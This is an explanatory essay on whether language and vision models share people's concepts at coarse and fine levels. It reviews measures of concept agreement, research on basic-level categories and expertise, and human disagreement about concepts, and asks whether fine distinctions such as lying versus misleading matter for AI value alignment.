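# Do People and AI Models Agree on Fine Distinctions, and Do Human Values Depend on Them?

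## What is being claimed, and how is agreement on a concept measured?

People sort things into nested categories. A beagle is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Psychologists place "dog" at the basic level, the middle level of a taxonomy. People usually name this level first because it tells them a lot for little effort. "Animal" belongs to the broader superordinate level and "beagle" to the narrower subordinate level. Coarse distinctions are those between broad groups, such as animals and furniture, while fine distinctions are those among the things within one such group.

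Neural networks, the trained systems behind today's language and image models, form groupings of their own. A network represents each word or image as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar items have embeddings that lie close together. These groupings emerge from training, so researchers have to find out afterwards how well they match the human ones. Concept agreement is how closely a person and a model agree in what they put under a concept, how they grade its members and what they infer from it. A common worry is that agreement is good on coarse distinctions and poor on fine ones, and that human values depend on the fine ones.

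Moral concepts also nest, though less neatly. Deceiving people is one way to harm them, though some deceptions harm nobody. Lying is one way to deceive, and misleading people with true statements is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the example of a speaker who believes that the board will meet on Wednesday and not on Thursday. She tells a colleague that there is no meeting on Thursday, hoping he will conclude that there is none all week. On the most widely accepted definition, a liar makes a statement she doesn't believe in order to get somebody else to believe it. This speaker believes what she said, so she hasn't lied, though she may cause her colleague to miss the meeting.

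Many people think the difference between lying and misleading matters morally, and *Lying vs misleading* explains one reason. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for your friend. That rule is easier to accept if it allows you to mislead the murderer with a true statement. A model could recognize deception reliably but draw the line between lying and misleading in a different place than people do. It would then agree with people about which statements are deceptive but disagree about whether some of them are wrong. AI developers already depend on words of this kind. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models sets high standards of honesty, and the effect of those standards depends on what a model classifies as honest.

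### The argument

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. Agreement between people and models falls as distinctions get finer.
2. Human values turn on fine distinctions.
3. So models part from people where it matters.

Premise 1 is that models agree with people less as categories get narrower. A model that confuses beagles with foxhounds does not establish this, since it might do just as badly on broad categories. To support the premise, researchers have to test a model against people with the same kind of question at several levels, from broad to narrow, and find that agreement between the model and people falls more than agreement among people does. They also have to specify which people, because many adults can't tell a beagle from a foxhound, and a model that names both correctly would disagree with them.

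There is also a theoretical reason to doubt premise 1. Some alignment researchers think that the world itself favours certain concepts, so that many different learning systems settle on the same ones, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that if the hypothesis basically holds, most human concepts translate faithfully into a strong AI's own terms. It still gives a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the opposing view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI.

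Premise 2 concerns value-relevant distinctions, the ones that change how good, bad, permitted or forbidden people judge something to be. It would be true if a large share of these distinctions were between very similar concepts. That isn't obvious, because some very coarse distinctions, such as the one between a person and a chair, matter enormously to people's value judgments.

The best-known argument for something like premise 2 is Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with almost all of human value except boredom, which spends eternity replaying one optimized experience. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, compares this to dialling a phone number with nine of its ten digits right, which doesn't connect you to somebody 90 per cent like your friend. These examples support premise 2 only indirectly, because each of Yudkowsky's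 minds lacks a whole component of human value, such as boredom or any concern for whether a discovery is real, and hasn't simply confused two neighbouring concepts. They support the idea that a small omission can do great damage, but a further argument is needed to show that blurring neighbouring concepts is an error of that sort. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho, 2023) supplies part of that argument. It argues that people's values depend on the concepts through which they see a situation, so a system that misreads the concepts will also misread the values. This applies to coarse concepts as much as to fine ones.

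Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the fine distinctions on which models and people disagree are the ones human values depend on. If models differ from people in how they tell warblers apart but agree with them on the difference between lying and misleading, there is much less reason to worry. The conclusion also depends on how much mismatch a system can tolerate. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that a classifier of cat pictures has to match human judgment on enough images, not on every one, and he thinks safe AI behaviour may be similar. He grants that small flaws would be ruinous in a system that optimizes the long-run future extremely hard, but argues that nobody should be aiming to build one.

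### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Researchers use "fine-grained" to mean several things. One is depth in a taxonomy, where telling a beagle from a terrier takes a finer distinction than telling a dog from a cat. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) uses the same kind of hierarchy, going from "animal" to "bear" to "grizzly bear".

Sometimes they mean typicality, which is how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. People judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, although a penguin is just as much a bird and is no deeper in the taxonomy. Typicality ranks the members of a category but doesn't divide them into subcategories.

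And sometimes they mean the exact ordering of near neighbours, such as whether a beagle is more like a foxhound or a spaniel. Breed names don't settle that, and neither do typicality ratings, since two breeds can be equally typical dogs and look nothing alike.

Agreement on the moral example can be divided in the same way. A model might have the taxonomy right, in that it separates clear lies from clear cases of misleading. It could still differ from people about typicality, such as how good an example of a lie it is to say something false for an eavesdropper to hear. It could also differ about which cases are neighbours, by placing a misleading truth closer to tactful silence than to a lie.

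A result about one of these therefore does not necessarily hold for the others. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) counts typicality as a fine-grained distinction and reports that language models fall short on such distinctions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for comparisons among items of the same category, and reports that vision models have more trouble with broad relations than with these. The two findings are compatible because the papers tested different abilities in different kinds of model.

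### Ways of measuring agreement

The simplest test is to show a person and a model the same item and compare their labels. Matching labels are weak evidence of matching concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, cite an image classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. As long as wolves appear with snow, its labels match people's. They connect the problem to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit, and the pointing doesn't show which.

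Clustering scores compare whole groupings. Shani and colleagues took 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They used an algorithm to split the models' embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored the overlap. One of their scores, the adjusted Rand index, counts how often both groupings put a pair of items together or both keep it apart, then corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose people group robin with sparrow and chair with table, while a model puts robin, sparrow and chair in one cluster and table in another. The two groupings treat three of the six pairs alike, but any split of these four items into three and one would have done the same, so the adjusted index is zero. Another of their scores, adjusted mutual information, reflects how well an item's cluster predicts its human category,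 also corrected for chance. Neither score measures order inside a category, so two models with identical clusters get the same scores even if they rank the birds in opposite orders.

To measure agreement on typicality, researchers start with human ratings of how good an example each item is of its category. In ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1975, an orange is a very good example of a fruit and a squash a much poorer one. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding lies to the embedding of its category's name, and calculated the rank correlation between closeness and the human ratings. This correlation is 1 if the two orderings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

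The closeness of a model's embeddings and its answer to the question "How typical a bird is a robin?" are different measures, and a model could match people on one but not the other. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with sorting algorithms. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same list by different steps, so identical behaviour doesn't show that two systems work the same way. If their behaviour differs, though, there is a difference in either their representations or how they get from those to an answer.

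In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) describes how to read a choice from embeddings alone. The odd one out is the item left over from the most similar pair. To get probabilities, the paper gives each of the three pairs a weight of e^(s/T), where s is the pair's similarity and T is the "temperature"; a higher T makes the choices less decisive. The probability that an item is the odd one out is the weight of the other two items' pair divided by the sum of all three weights. If a beagle and a terrier have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 with a trout, the trout is the odd one out with a probability of about 79 per cent at T = 1 and 58 per cent at T = 2.

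Measured agreement depends a lot on which triplets the researchers choose. The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million human choices about random triplets of photographs, covering 1,854 objects. Three random objects seldom come from one narrow category, so the dataset mostly tests coarse distinctions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues collected separate judgments for coarse triplets, which mix broadly different categories; fine triplets, which come from within one category; and triplets that test where a category's boundary lies.

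Researchers can also compare all the similarities at once, using representational similarity analysis. They make one table of the distances between every pair of items for people and another for the model, then correlate the two tables. This works even for systems that have no units in common. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses it to compare networks with human brain scans, recordings from macaques and people's similarity judgments. But the correlation can hide disagreement within categories. If 100 items fall into ten categories of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs lie inside a category, so a model could get the similarities within categories wrong and still score well by having the coarse structure right.

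Comparing tables can also make two systems look more different than they are. The 2023 survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues describes a hypothetical system that encodes signal A in 99 per cent of its neurons and signal B in the remaining 1 per cent, and another with the proportions reversed. Both systems hold the same information, but their tables look very different. Some researchers therefore first fit a set of weights that brings a model's embeddings as close as possible to the human data. However, fitting can make models harder to tell apart. Avitan and Golan used each of 20 fitted vision models to generate artificial odd-one-out answers, then refitted all 20 to those answers. Even with millions of triplets, the model that had produced the answers matched them best less than 80 per cent of the time. A high score after fitting is good evidence that a model contains the information people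 use, but weaker evidence that it organizes that information as people do.

In free listing, people and models write down the properties they associate with a thing (a robin flies, has feathers, eats worms), and researchers count the overlap instead of comparing similarities. People and models can also list examples of a category. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* collected examples from people for 187 concrete Italian words and tested models separately on generating examples, category induction and judging typicality. Of all these methods, property lists come closest to what people infer from a concept, because people would use such a list to guess what an unfamiliar bird is like. But the lists are hard to score, because people leave out obvious properties. Few people write that a robin breathes, so finding it only in a model's list doesn't necessarily show disagreement.

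### Chance level and human ceiling

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level and the human ceiling. The chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is one in three on the odd-one-out task and zero for a correlation or an adjusted clustering score. The human ceiling is the level of agreement people reach with one another. To estimate it for THINGS, Avitan and Golan used 1,000 triplets that 30 people had all judged. They compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other 29, and the two matched 67.8 per cent of the time on average. A model that scores 65 per cent on this task is therefore close to the ceiling, even though its score may look mediocre.

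We can put scores on a common scale by subtracting chance from the model's score and dividing by the difference between the ceiling and chance. This matters for premise 1 because the ceiling varies by level. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found human agreement of 61.9 per cent on coarse triplets, 65.9 per cent on fine ones and 89.2 per cent on boundary ones. A model that scores 60 per cent on both coarse and boundary triplets is therefore much closer to human agreement on the coarse ones. It has covered (60 − 33.3) / (61.9 − 33.3), or about 93 per cent, of the distance from chance to human agreement on the coarse triplets, but only (60 − 33.3) / (89.2 − 33.3), or about 48 per cent, on the boundary ones.

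*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) divides each raw score by its ceiling without first subtracting the chance score. This is reasonable for correlations, where chance is zero, but on the THINGS task it would give pure guessing a score of 49 per cent of human performance.

A model can score above the human ceiling when it is scored against majority answers. If people split 60 to 40 over a triplet, a typical person matches the majority 60 per cent of the time, while a model that always gives the majority answer matches it every time. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues score models this way, and some of their retrained models exceed the human ceiling. Such a model predicts the average person well, but it doesn't necessarily understand dogs better than people do. If models were scored against individual people's answers, none could do better than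 always giving the majority answer, except by luck.

The ceiling may be low for moral concepts because people hold rival versions of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no definition of lying is universally accepted. Suppose there is a meeting on Thursday after all, but the speaker in the board example doesn't know it. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines a lie as a false statement made with an intention to deceive, so by that definition she lied. By the more widely accepted definition she still didn't, because she believed what she said. A model that follows either definition will disagree with people who hold the other, however well it was trained.

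## How do people's own categories change with level, expertise and purpose?

Any test of concept agreement compares models with people, but people's own categories vary. An experienced birdwatcher sees a chipping sparrow where most people see a bird. Tanaka and Philibert (2022) compare this with a car enthusiast who recognizes a 1964 Ford Mustang when a novice notices only an old, noisy sports car. To say that models differ from people on fine distinctions, researchers first need to know when people draw such distinctions and how much people agree about them.

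### The level people prefer

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that the attributes of real things come in clusters. Creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur, and things that look like chairs are usually things you can sit on. Many psychologists and anthropologists in the 1970s instead thought of the world as a continuum that children learn to divide using the words of their language. Rosch and colleagues predicted that people would prefer the broadest level of a taxonomy at which the members of a category still have a lot in common.

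To test this, they chose nine taxonomies, including furniture, tools and birds. Each had one superordinate name, three names they expected to be basic and six subordinate names. Two hundred students listed attributes, with 20 students for each name, and the researchers kept an attribute only if at least six of the 20 listed it. "Furniture" had three such attributes. Basic-level pieces of furniture, such as chairs and tables, had 9.0 on average, and subordinates, such as kitchen chairs, had 10.3. The step from furniture to chair therefore adds most of the information, and the step from chair to kitchen chair adds little. Seven judges then checked the lists and unanimously agreed that none of the three attributes of furniture was true of furniture in general.

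Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when they use each object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four of 20 students put it at the same point in the same sequence. For example, people bend their knees after turning their back to a chair and before letting their weight down. Furniture as a whole had one shared movement. Basic-level categories such as chair had 11.7 on average, and subordinate categories such as kitchen chair had only slightly more, 12.3, because people sit on a kitchen chair much as they sit on any other.

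The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on words, so they traced the outlines of photographed objects from 16 basic-level categories, scaled them to the same area and measured how much they overlapped. In 15 of the categories, an outline overlapped more with others of its own kind (a shirt with other shirts) than with different things from the same superordinate category (a shirt with a shoe). The researchers then drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. When both outlines came from the same basic-level category, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 drawings on average. When the outlines came from two different kinds of furniture, for example, students who recognized neither kind did no better than chance at identifying the drawing as furniture.

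People's behaviour fits these measurements. Students who named pictures of the objects used basic-level names almost 99 per cent of the time, even when only subordinate names would distinguish some of the objects in the set. They did this though they knew the superordinate names and most of the subordinate ones. In another experiment, students heard a name, then saw a picture and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. They confirmed basic-level names in 535 milliseconds on average, superordinate names in 591 and subordinate names in 659. Three-year-olds who had to pick the two pictures that belonged together from a set of three were right 99 per cent of the time when the two showed the same basic kind, and 55 per cent of the time when they matched only at the superordinate level, as a cat and a fish do.

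Rosch and colleagues found that the basic level for their students was "tree", "fish" and "bird". They had expected it to be "oak", "trout" and "sparrow", because anthropologists had reported that people naturally group plants by genus, such as oak or maple. The students listed nine attributes for trees in general and only 10.3 on average for kinds such as oak, and several of them confused oaks with maples. The level that gives people the most information depends on what they know as well as on how the world is arranged.

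Rosch and colleagues made these claims only about concrete objects. They pointed out that abstract categories such as causality or democracy can't depend on shape and movement in the same way. Their results therefore offer a way to think about categories such as lying and deception, but no direct evidence about which level people prefer for them.

### Seeing the animal before the bird

Rosch and colleagues inferred from the reaction times that people first recognize an object at its basic level and work out the broader and narrower categories afterwards. Experiments with very brief displays cast doubt on this. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) flashed photographs of natural scenes for 26 milliseconds and asked people to lift a finger whenever they saw a target. The target was any animal in some blocks, and a bird or a dog in others. People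 took slightly less than 400 milliseconds on average to respond when the target was any animal, and 40 to 65 milliseconds longer when it was a bird or a dog.

The extra time depended on what the non-target pictures showed. In the blocks where people looked for birds or dogs, half of these pictures showed other animals, and those caused most of the errors. Macé and colleagues then had 14 people look for dogs among non-targets that were all animals, half animals or no animals. When no other animals appeared, people spotted dogs as fast as they spotted animals. People need the extra time to tell a dog from another animal, such as a cat, but not to tell it from a building.

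Macé and colleagues suggest that the visual system first forms a coarse representation, which is enough to recognise an "animal", and needs more analysis to recognise a "bird". Rosch's students also had to connect each picture with a word, which could favour the basic level. Birds resemble one another closely, so what a person learns about one bird, including its name, carries over quickly to the rest. On this account, people can detect the broad category first and still find the basic-level name first.

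Therefore, no single task reveals *the* level at which people categorize, and anyone who compares a model with people at several levels has to control the alternatives in each test. Telling dogs from cars and telling dogs from wolves both test the basic level, but only the second requires a fine distinction.

### A formula for the most useful level

Knowing that something is an animal doesn't let you predict much about it. Knowing that it is a chipping sparrow lets you predict a lot, but to have that advantage for every bird you would need a great many categories, most of them very similar to their neighbours. Corter and Gluck (1992) looked for a measure that captures this trade-off. They began with two familiar answers to the question of why organisms categorize at all: categories are useful for what an organism has to do, and they store information efficiently. Category utility connects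 the two by measuring how much better you can predict features once you know the category:

CU = (1/K) × Σ_c P(c) × Σ_f [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

K is the number of categories at a level, and P(c) is the share of all items that are in category c. P(f) is the share of all items that have feature f, and P(f|c) is the share of items in category c that have feature f.

The squares come from assuming that you guess a feature as often as it occurs. If half of all the animals you meet have wings and you guess "wings" half of the time, you will correctly guess "wings" for a quarter of the animals, which is 0.5². If you are told which animals are birds, and all birds have wings, you can guess "wings" for every bird and always be right. The gain for birds is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The formula adds up these gains over all features, weights each category by its size and divides by the number of categories.

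This example has eight animals, four of them birds and four fish. The birds and the fish each divide into two subordinate kinds of two animals. All eight animals share one feature. Birds and fish each have three features that the other group lacks. Each subordinate kind also has m features of its own, where m is initially 1.

Putting all eight in the single category "animal" gives a score of 0, because you learn nothing new about any of them from knowing it is an animal.

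At the basic level, learning that an animal is a bird raises the probability of each of the three bird features from one half to 1, which counts as 0.75 each. It lowers the probability of each of the three fish features from one half to 0, which counts as −0.25 each, so the six features contribute 1.5. The probability of the feature of each subordinate kind of bird rises from one quarter to one half, and that of each kind of fish falls from one quarter to 0. Together these changes add 0.25, for a total of 1.75. The total for fish is the same, so the weighted sum is also 1.75, and dividing by the two categories gives 0.875.

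At the subordinate level, the bird and fish features contribute 1.5 as before. The animal's own special feature goes from one quarter to 1, a gain of 0.9375, and the three special features of other kinds fall to 0, a loss of 0.1875. The total is 2.25, which is higher than at the basic level, but it is now divided by four categories, so the score is 0.5625.

The basic level wins because the formula charges for every extra category. The result changes when the subordinate kinds have more features of their own:

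| Features of each subordinate kind (m) | Animal | Basic level | Subordinate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5625 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.9375 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

Once m exceeds 6, the subordinate level has the highest score. This suggests an explanation of expertise. The score depends on the features a person knows, so learning to notice beak shapes, songs and wing bars increases m even though the birds haven't changed.

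This explanation is too simple, though. In this arrangement, the subordinate level is preferred only when m, the number of special features known for each subordinate kind, exceeds the number of features per basic kind multiplied by the number of subordinate kinds within it, here 3 × 2 = 6. With ten species of bird and ten of fish, an expert would need to know more than 30 special features of each species. Real birdwatchers know many more than ten species, so if the formula fully explained their categories, most of them would still think "bird" rather than the species.

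### What experts do differently

One of the participants studied by Rosch and colleagues happened to have worked as an aeroplane mechanic, and he listed far more attributes for aeroplanes than other people did. He pictured planes from below, with their engines, while others pictured them from the top or side. He also moved differently around different types of engine. But he still thought single-engine and twin-engine Cessnas were quite similar.

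Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested this observation in *Object Categories and Expertise*. Each experiment included 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts, all with at least ten years of experience. None was an expert in both fields, so each person was an expert on one kind of animal and a novice on the other. This design rules out the possibility that experts write longer lists or press keys faster than other people whatever the subject.

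First the participants listed features for "animal", for "dog" and "bird", and for particular kinds such as "beagle" and "robin". Tanaka and Taylor counted a feature as new at a level if the same person hadn't already listed it for a broader category. For example, "has wings" is new for birds but not for robins. Outside their own field, people listed many more new features at the basic level than at the subordinate level, as Rosch's students had. Within it, they listed almost as many at the subordinate level. For particular kinds of bird, the bird experts gave about five new features of behaviour or habitat, and the dog experts gave about three. Dog experts had no such advantage on the behaviour of particular breeds, but they knew more about the parts of dogs.

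Next the participants named pictures as quickly as they could. The pictures of dogs and birds were mixed with 78 others to hide the study's purpose. Experts used subordinate names for 57 per cent of the pictures from their own field and 21 per cent of those from the other field. The difference was much larger for birds. Bird experts used subordinate names for 74 per cent of the bird pictures, while dog experts used them for 40 per cent of the dog pictures.

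Finally they confirmed or rejected category names, as in Rosch's experiment. Rosch had taken all her false names from a different superordinate category, so that "delicious apple" might come before a picture of a chair. Tanaka and Taylor used closer alternatives at the subordinate level, such as "crow" before a picture of a robin, though they chose pairs that look fairly different. The average times for correct matches, in milliseconds, were these:

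| Participants and pictures | Subordinate | Basic | Superordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts, dogs | 608 | 630 | 753 |
| Dog experts, birds | 824 | 737 | 826 |
| Bird experts, birds | 635 | 616 | 704 |
| Bird experts, dogs | 731 | 638 | 665 |

People were about 90 milliseconds slower to confirm a subordinate name than a basic one for things outside their field, but this gap almost disappeared within their field. For example, a dog expert recognizes a collie as a collie about as fast as she recognizes it as a dog.

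Tanaka and Taylor conclude that expertise makes the subordinate level more accessible but leaves the basic level where it is. By Rosch's measures, the basic level is the broadest one at which things have a similar shape, and dogs have a similar shape however much a person knows about them. Kathy Johnson and Carolyn Mervis (1997), in *Effects of Varying Levels of Expertise on the Basic Level of Categorization*, came to a similar view by comparing people with different amounts of knowledge about songbirds. As knowledge increased, narrower levels gained the advantages of the basic level, and for the most advanced experts these extended to individual species of songbird. The original basic level kept its advantages too. An expert and a novice can therefore agree completely about what is a bird but differ a great deal over sparrows.

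Experts are also more accurate. Hagen, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *A perceptual field test in object experts using gaze-contingent eye tracking*, gave bird experts and novices a screening test that asked whether two pictures showed birds of the same species. They scored people with d′, which measures how well someone tells same-species pairs from different-species pairs and is 0 for guessing. Experts averaged 1.86 and novices 0.87. Two self-nominated experts from an online forum scored below 0.66, lower than the average novice, and the researchers replaced them with people whom other birdwatchers recommended. Because self-nominated experts can score this low, studies that compare a model with experts should test the experts first.

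Knowledge doesn't always make categories more distinct. Tanaka and Taylor mention an earlier study by Gregory Murphy and Jack Wright in which expert clinical psychologists had less distinct categories for troubled children than undergraduates did. They suggest that abstract categories may be organized differently from categories of objects. A novice may have a stereotype of an aggressive child, while a clinician has met many children who fit several descriptions at once. Moral categories could well be more like these clinical categories than like dog breeds. If so, people who have thought hard about deception might see more overlap between lying and misleading than other people.

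### Categories serve a purpose

To explain the difference between the dog experts and the bird experts, Tanaka and Taylor point to what people do with their knowledge. Identifying species quickly is almost the definition of birdwatching. Dog experts mostly handle, train, groom and breed dogs of one or two breeds, and only one in the study had worked directly with the breeds in the naming pictures. Category utility doesn't explain the difference. Both groups listed about as many new features at the subordinate level as at the basic level, which corresponds to m = 3 in the worked case. The basic level still scores higher there, yet the bird experts strongly preferred subordinate names.

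Tree experts are a clearer case, because people with different jobs can know the same trees. In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Douglas Medin and colleagues (1997) asked taxonomists, landscape workers and park maintenance workers to sort trees into groups. Taxonomists and maintenance workers both sorted by physical form, though they weighted features differently. Landscape workers sorted by what the trees were useful for. The researchers then asked which trees were likely to share some new property. Taxonomists and maintenance workers reasoned in line with their own groups, but landscape workers did not. They evidently had a second way of grouping trees for questions about biology that their sorting hadn't revealed.

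Purpose also affects typicality. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each was. Novices gave high ratings to familiar trees, while experts preferred very tall ones, which come close to an ideal of what a tree should be. Neither result fits the common theory that the best examples of a category are those most similar to its other members. The two groups could agree about which of the 48 were trees and still disagree about which were the best examples.

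Some of what looks like expertise in one place is ordinary knowledge in another. Tanaka and Taylor cite research on the Tzeltal Maya of Mexico, who usually identify common plants at the level of "oak" rather than "tree", and whose children learn the more specific names first. Compared with people who live among trees, the students who could not tell an oak from a maple were unusual. In *The Native Mind*, a review of how people in different cultures think about plants and animals, Medin and Atran argue that results from the usual study participants, who live in industrialized societies, often don't hold for people in general.

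You could adapt category utility to these differences by weighting each feature by how much it matters to someone's purposes. A landscape worker would give a high weight to a tree's usefulness along a street, and a taxonomist would give it almost none. The best level would then depend on the person and the task. This bears on the claim that human values depend on fine distinctions, because values partly determine those weights. If someone badly needs to know whether a mushroom is edible, one feature that separates two similar species can outweigh all the features they share.

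### How far people agree

Even people with similar knowledge and no special purpose disagree about ordinary words. The US Supreme Court once had to decide whether a tomato is a vegetable, because the import tax depended on the answer. The court followed the word's ordinary meaning and ruled that tomatoes are vegetables, although botanists call them fruit. McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories*, found that people disagree most about items that are only moderately typical of a category. When asked whether bookends are furniture, people disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers in a later session.

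People can disagree about such cases in two ways, which Verheyen and Storms (2013) set out to separate in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*. Suppose two people think a sport is something physically demanding. One counts hiking but not darts, and the other counts both because she requires less exertion. They use the same criterion with different cut-offs, which Verheyen and Storms call vagueness. A third person thinks a sport needs rules and competition, so he counts darts but not hiking. He uses a different criterion, which they call ambiguity. The pattern of people's answers distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. If everybody used the same criterion, you could put all the activities in one order, and people would differ only in how far down the list they went. Apart from occasional slips, nobody would accept darts and reject hiking while somebody else did the opposite.

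Verheyen and Storms had 250 first-year psychology students judge 24 items for each of eight categories, including fish, tools, vegetables and sports. They then fitted a statistical model that sorts people into hidden groups. Members of a group share one ordering of the items, but each has their own cut-off. The further an item lies above someone's cut-off, the more likely that person is to accept it as a member of the category. The researchers tried one to five groups for each category. One group would have been enough if the students had differed only in their cut-offs, but it wasn't, even though they were all taking the same course at the same university. The groups also emphasized different attributes. This suggests that people disagree partly about what a category is, as well as about where its boundary lies.

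In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a concept people hold. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each person received one target, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of alternatives, such as a whale and a penguin, and said which of each pair was more similar to the target. Everyone answered each question twice, and the two answers matched in 88 per cent of cases, so people weren't choosing at random.

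The researchers then grouped people by their patterns of answers. Their method favors few groups and adds another only when doing so explains the answers considerably better. It allows for noise by assuming that the answers of two people with the same concept would match about as often as one person's repeated answers match. To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If a survey finds only one animal from each of many species, there are probably more species it hasn't found. In the simplest version, you square the number of species seen once, divide by twice the number seen twice, and add roughly the result to the number of species found. For example, eight groups in the sample, including four with one person and two with two people, would suggest about 12 in the population.

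Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning. Concepts of politicians had more variants than concepts of animals. For every question, people also guessed how many others out of 100 would give the same answer. They overestimated, largely unaware that other people had different concepts. Marti and colleagues think this hinders political debate, where arguments often depend on words such as "equity" or "peace".

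They report that agreement between people averaged 50 per cent, ranging from 33 to 62 per cent across concepts, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures can't be simple counts of matching answers. If a fraction p of people choose one of two answers, two random people match with a probability of p² + (1 − p)², which is never less than one half. An average of 50 per cent would require an almost even split on every question, including whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and 33 per cent couldn't occur in a sample of this size. The figures probably reflect a stricter measure. The count of variants is the better result to rely on because it doesn't depend on them.

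The variants may also be less deep than they sound. A penguin is like a chicken in its ancestry and like a seal in where it lives, and the question doesn't specify which kind of similarity counts. Someone who consistently answers by habitat will land in a different group from someone who answers by ancestry, even if they know the same facts about penguins. They might agree if the question gave them a clear purpose. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity judgments depend on which features people compare, but reply that a stable difference in the answers still shows some underlying difference.

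Other measures also show only moderate agreement. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites earlier work on how far people's similarity judgments agree. Depending on the category, such as fruits or birds, agreement ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 when people rated pairs of words, and from 0.45 to 0.66 when they chose which of two words was closer to a third. Yet people with different concepts usually manage to talk to each other. Kabbach and Herbelot argue that conversation only requires concepts compatible enough to avoid a clash over the matter at hand. For example, two people can go birdwatching together without discovering that they disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal.

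### What to ask of a model

The human ceiling varied by level in the judgments that Muttenthaler and colleagues collected, and it is a fair standard for a model only if it comes from the right people. If a model and students disagree about species of sparrow, only a comparison with tested experts can show whether the model is better or worse than the students. Even an expert taxonomist's sorting is the wrong benchmark for judging whether a model would serve landscape workers well.

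Averaging everyone's answers can produce a standard that no person meets. Suppose half of a group judges sports by exertion and considers hiking much more of a sport than darts, while the other half judges by rules and thinks the opposite. Their average rates hiking and darts equally, which nobody in the group does. A model that matches the average would score highly without sharing anyone's concept of a sport. A better test is whether a single person from one of these halves could have given all the model's answers, and whether the model repeats its answers when asked again, as people did 88 per cent of the time in the study by Marti and colleagues.

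Variation among people's concepts cannot explain a model's errors on clear cases, such as failing to classify a chair as furniture. People disagree about whether bookends are furniture, but nearly everyone agrees that a chair is.

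## Do language models match people on broad categories but not on finer structure?

The best-known evidence that language models match people's broad categories but not the structure inside them comes from Shani and colleagues. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, taken from three classic sets of human ratings, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. Most of the categories are superordinate, such as furniture and vehicles, but a few are basic-level, such as birds. They tested more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

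A language model first looks up a stored embedding for each word or piece of a word. It then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, which revise them using the surrounding text. Shani and colleagues tested both the stored embeddings and the revised ones from every layer, after putting each item in a neutral sentence such as "This is a robin."

Clustering the items by embedding produced groups that agreed with the human categories well above chance. Adjusted mutual information, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged about 0.45 for the stored embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT, a 340-million-parameter model that Google released in 2018, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec, a 2013 system that gives each word a single fixed embedding, did about as well as the best layers of recent models. But a table in the paper's appendix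 casts doubt on these figures. It gives BERT's stored embeddings scores of only 0.16 to 0.27, and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B less than 0.04. It also lists negative values for a score that can't be negative, so some entries must be wrong or mislabelled.

Agreement was much weaker within categories. Most models' correlations with the human typicality ratings were below 0.2. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.12 and 0.16 on the three sets of ratings. BERT scored 0.38 on the smallest set, which has 48 items, and 0.28 and 0.25 on the others. Some of the oldest and smallest systems did best. Word2Vec scored between 0.35 and 0.44, and two text encoders from CLIP, a system that matches pictures with captions, scored between 0.28 and 0.53. The correlations were also weak when the researchers translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian.

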